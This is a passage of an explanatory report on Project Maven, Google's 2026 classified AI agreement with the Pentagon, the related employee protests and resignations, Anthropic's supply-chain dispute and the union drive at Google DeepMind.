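The figures also leave out civilian deaths, which Maven's supporters have long said better detection would reduce. In August 2021, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. One member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for delaying software that he believed would have saved them. Software that spots people near a target could prevent some deaths, but the military had mistaken an aid worker for a militant, and correctly labelling his car would not have corrected that mistake. In 2018, academic critics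 had warned of much the same weakness.

Faster targeting can also offset a gain in accuracy. If a military strikes ten times as many targets, its error rate has to fall by 90 percent to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same. Kraus argued that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. He concluded that the overall effect on civilian deaths was unclear, and the published evidence does not settle the question.

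Better evidence would include how long officers spent on each target and how many sources they used to check it. Manson said the military would have to release such information for outsiders to judge whether it was vetting targets properly. The system might make this easier because it tags each piece of data, which leaves a trail for investigators. But the Pentagon has kept Maven's budget classified and exempted the project from freedom of information requests for years. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm in November 2026 who ran the Maven Smart System.

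### When did Maven become a permanent programme?

Sources date Project Maven's status as a "program of record" to both 2023 and 2026 because the Pentagon made two separate decisions about it. The Pentagon uses the term for an established programme with its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan.

Around 2022 the Pentagon began dividing most of Project Maven between its Chief Digital and AI Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). The NGA's share, called NGA Maven, covers AI for analysing images and maps. The NGA made it a program of record on 7 November 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023).

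On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September and to move its administration from the NGA to the digital office. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the Pentagon declined to explain how this differed from the 2023 decision, citing operational security. It is unclear whether officials met the September deadline.

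The software was spreading before the order. In May 2024, Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, initially for five of the military's major commands. A year later, the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon requested over $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to widen access further, according to *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (Vincent, 2026).

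### Did the protesters foresee this, or only change the supplier?

The protesters were right about where Maven was heading. Manson concluded that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects, although officials said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. She also found that the team had been trying from the beginning to put AI on drones, and perhaps on missiles. She called the campaigners' concerns "well-founded". Her evidence is persuasive because much of it comes from people who built the system and are proud of it. The protesters did not need inside knowledge to see where Maven was heading, since Shanahan had named targeting as a likely use in 2017.

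The protesters' success did little to stop Project Maven, since other companies took over the work. The protest may have delayed the programme by some months while Cukor found a replacement. But Manson said the technology was "extremely shonky" for years after the first trials, so technical problems probably held the programme back more than Google's departure did.

Palantir, which replaced Google as a supplier, had none of Google's reluctance about military work, but its position now worries some defence officials for commercial reasons. One former senior official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would be locked in to Palantir for a decade if Maven became the military's main command platform. Outsiders have also found it harder to learn what the software does since Maven was exempted from information requests. The exemption began not long after the Google controversy, though the timing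 does not prove that the protest caused it.

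## Google's 2026 classified agreement and the new protests

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work. More than 600 employees had urged Sundar Pichai to refuse, but this time the company did not back down. It had been returning to defence work for about five years.

### Project Nimbus and the return to Pentagon work

Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, in 2021, while Google's 2018 AI Principles were still in force. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to a particular government body. Google had therefore given up some control over a government customer well before its classified agreement with the Pentagon.

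Google has said that its work for Israel is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". But The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reported that Israel's defence ministry and military were both Nimbus customers. Breese wrote that training materials leaked in 2022 showed the ministry could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. Google's statement describes the purpose of the contract, which offers little assurance if the company cannot refuse military users.

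In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at several Google offices. *Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that police arrested nine of them and that Google fired 28 workers, then roughly 20 more. Wired's article on the protest, *Google Workers Protest Cloud Contract With Israel’s Government* (Haskins, 2024), appeared on 17 April 2024, according to the academic blog Virtually Islamic. It was about the workers' campaign, while documents on the contract's military side came out through other outlets, including The Intercept.

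Wired's November 2021 article on Google's return to Pentagon work gives some of the business background. The magazine interviewed Jerry McGinn, who ran George Mason University's centre for government contracting and expected contracts shared among several cloud suppliers to become common (George Mason University, 2021). Google had dropped out of the bidding for the single-supplier JEDI cloud contract in 2018, but by November 2021 it wanted a share of the multi-supplier successor. Carpenter (2021), in *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts*, expected another fight with staff.

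In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google an award of up to $200 million for AI work.

### The terms of the April 2026 agreement

Google signed the classified agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, a person familiar with it told Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) also reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the deal, and that Google confirmed it had amended an existing contract and would provide API access. The Information, a technology news site, made the detailed terms public, but neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the contract.

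Two later articles help separate the agreement's confirmed terms from the reported ones. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cited its own source for the main permission, and Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quoted the key clauses.

| Term | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use of Google's AI for classified work | Confirmed | A Pentagon official, to Bloomberg |
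| API access under an amended contract | Confirmed | A Google spokesperson, to Bloomberg |
| "Any lawful government purpose" | Reported, partly corroborated | The Information; an unnamed source confirmed "all lawful use" to Axios |
| Language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Reported, though Google has publicly stated a similar position | Wording quoted by Transformer |
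| No right for Google to veto operational decisions | Reported | Wording quoted by Transformer |
| Google adjusts safety settings at the government's request | Reported | The Information, cited by Axios |

The phrase "any lawful government purpose" ties the limits on use to the law instead of Google's own policies, and the law permits more than many employees assumed. Federal agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and use AI to assemble it into detailed profiles. Legal experts described this to Beatrice Nolan (2026) as mass surveillance in practice, in Fortune's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

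According to the wording Transformer quoted, the Pentagon "should not" use the AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons unless people exercise "appropriate" oversight and control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, pointed out that "should not" is weaker than "shall not" and puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The weapons language covers target selection, but "appropriate" is also vague enough that having an officer approve the software's suggestions every 45 seconds, as one Maven user thought possible, might qualify.

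Google also reportedly has no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". It must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, which Bullock read as a duty to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock was more cautious because OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and other clauses might undo its assurances.

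### Why a classified network limits what Google can check

A company that sells access to an AI model usually runs the model on its own servers, so it can log customers' requests, look for ones that break its rules and close accounts. On a classified network, the requests and answers are secret, so most of Google's staff cannot see them. Employees with security clearance might see some while maintaining the system, but they could not discuss them with colleagues who lack clearance.

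API access makes misuse harder to recognise, because the Pentagon's own programs send the requests. A request to rank vehicles by importance could look much the same whether the user is planning repairs or an air strike. Google might learn the purpose only if an official disclosed it or someone leaked it, and even then the reported terms would not let Google overrule the decision.

A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone. He was more worried about the precedent, because contracts that allow all lawful uses would be hard to tighten once the models became more capable.

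### Google's reply and the drone-swarm contest

A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company was committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google also said it was proud to belong to a broad group of AI and cloud companies supporting national security. In a memo, it told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so. Google did not explain in any of these statements how it would detect or stop a prohibited use.

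Google did turn down one military project that year. On 11 February, it told the government that it would leave a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology to turn spoken commands into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that it withdrew after an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

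The withdrawal suggests that Google's internal review could still stop a project a year after the company deleted its weapons pledge. But the contest was for a single product with an obvious military purpose, which ethics reviewers can assess before anyone builds it. They have much less to assess when a customer may use a general-purpose model for anything lawful.

### The letter and the resignations

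Employees had been lobbying against a deal for months. More than 100 of them urged Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google DeepMind and Google Research, to refuse any military contract that allowed domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 27 April more than 600 wrote to Pichai asking him to reject all classified work, because they considered this the only way to prevent misuse. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," they wrote, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

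Google signed the agreement the same day without telling its staff, who learned of it from news stories shared in group chats. In an internal newsletter, Kent Walker had supported an emerging "consensus" on lawful uses of AI but had not mentioned a deal. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands.

Two DeepMind researchers criticised the deal under their own names while they still worked there. Andreas Kirsch wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to be a senior research scientist at the lab, and called the contract's limits "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner complained that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

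Turner explained his departure in July in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He had taken his objections to Dean and drafted a framework of limits and oversight for government AI contracts, which he says was never evaluated. Dean was a promising person to approach because he had publicly condemned mass surveillance in February and, by Turner's account, signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. But he said nothing publicly when news of Google's agreement broke.

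Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, which she came to call "building the nice face of the devil". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday.

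Liguori spoke publicly although she had signed an agreement never to disparage Google, even after leaving. Breese reported that in early November a Google executive told British staff the company would not enforce that clause against former employees who criticised it. Liguori's campaign made it safer to criticise Google's military work but did not change the contracts.

### What happened to Anthropic when it refused

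Anthropic had refused similar terms in February. Its existing contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company would not relax those limits. The Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Under the law at issue, that means someone could sabotage or manipulate technology the government depends on.

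A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. The court rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

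By that reasoning, a supplier's safeguards can count as a security risk. Google signed five months before the ruling, but the Pentagon had already shown what it might do to a company that insisted on safeguards. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

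### Why did this protest fail when the 2018 protest succeeded?

Competition alone is a weak explanation for why Google signed, because Google also had rivals in 2018 and left Maven to them. When it signed in 2026, however, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already accepted the disputed terms. Google could say it was following the rest of the industry, and the Pentagon could use other models if Google refused. A refusal was therefore less likely to prevent harm, but Google was still free to refuse.

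Fewer people signed the 2026 letter, which had about 1,000 signatures a week after Google signed the agreement, by one DeepMind researcher's count, compared with an eventual total of nearly 5,000 in 2018. But the number of signatures has been a poor guide to results at Google. About 1,400 employees opposed its planned censored search service for China, which it never launched, while more than 2,600 protested without success after the company forced out Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, in 2020.

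Timing probably mattered more than the number of employees who protested. In 2018 employees had several months to campaign against a contract that was due to expire, and Google could satisfy them by not renewing it. In 2026 they had to stop an agreement before Google signed it, and many did not know about the negotiations. Once it had signed, Google would have had to back out of a new commitment to the Pentagon to satisfy them.

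Organising had also become harder. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

Fear of losing their jobs discourages some people from speaking out. An employee who gave her name as Angela told Hendrix that colleagues avoided even talking or reading about such campaigns. The Nimbus firings had shown that the danger was real. *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google has also offered voluntary exit packages to staff in five more countries since June 2026.

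Yet large petitions were evidently still possible. The Taiwanese site TechNews reported in *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026) that employees delivered a petition for better job protection to Pichai in July, signed by more than 4,500 people. Employees may have cared more about their jobs than about military contracts, or felt safer asking for severance pay than opposing a customer.

DeepMind's researchers have more security than most. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that their skills are scarce, the laboratory has had no layoffs in years and its managers worry about people leaving. Her account relies on Liguori and two anonymous union supporters, who have reason to emphasise their strength. Even if they are right, threatening to leave works only if management expects many researchers to leave.

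Government pressure is the better explanation for why Google accepted these terms. Pentagon officials complained in public and commissioned advice on ethics when Google left Maven, but they tried to remove Anthropic from the military's entire supply chain after it refused the Pentagon's demand to use AI for all lawful purposes in 2026. Google's executives have not said they signed out of fear. The company also left the drone contest without any reported penalty, though leaving a prize contest did not challenge that demand.

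Google had joined Nimbus, sought Pentagon cloud contracts and deleted its weapons pledge before the Anthropic dispute began, so the pressure on Anthropic cannot explain why Google first wanted defence work. In 2018 employees were pressing a company that had no published policy on military AI and was uneasy about the publicity, but by 2026 they were opposing a defence business that management had deliberately rebuilt.

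### The union bid at DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in London are now trying to regain influence through a union. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98 percent of its members who voted at the laboratory had backed a bid for recognition, according to Fortune's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026). Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionize", which was correct in the sense that the staff as a whole had not voted.

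The organisers want Google to end its work for the American and Israeli militaries and restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and the right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds. The union said its campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff stop working on core products such as Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

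Wired obtained the application that the CWU and another union, Unite, made on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles disputes over union recognition. The unions asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarised Wired's article.

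Wired also reported that the union drive began in February 2025, when Google dropped its weapons pledge, more than a year before the classified agreement. John Chadfield of the CWU told the magazine that management had treated the employees' concerns as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesperson responded that the company had "acted in good faith from the outset".

After a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google agreed to let Prospect, a different union, recruit at its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). This has made organising a little easier.

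The ballot had not taken place by 1 December. Wired reported that roughly 1,000 staff were eligible, while Steinhorn reported 1,200. She also reported that DeepMind's lawyers now argue a recognised union could negotiate over hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company accepts or which projects employees must work on. If that argument succeeds, employees could win the ballot and still have no right to bargain over the military work that led them to organise.
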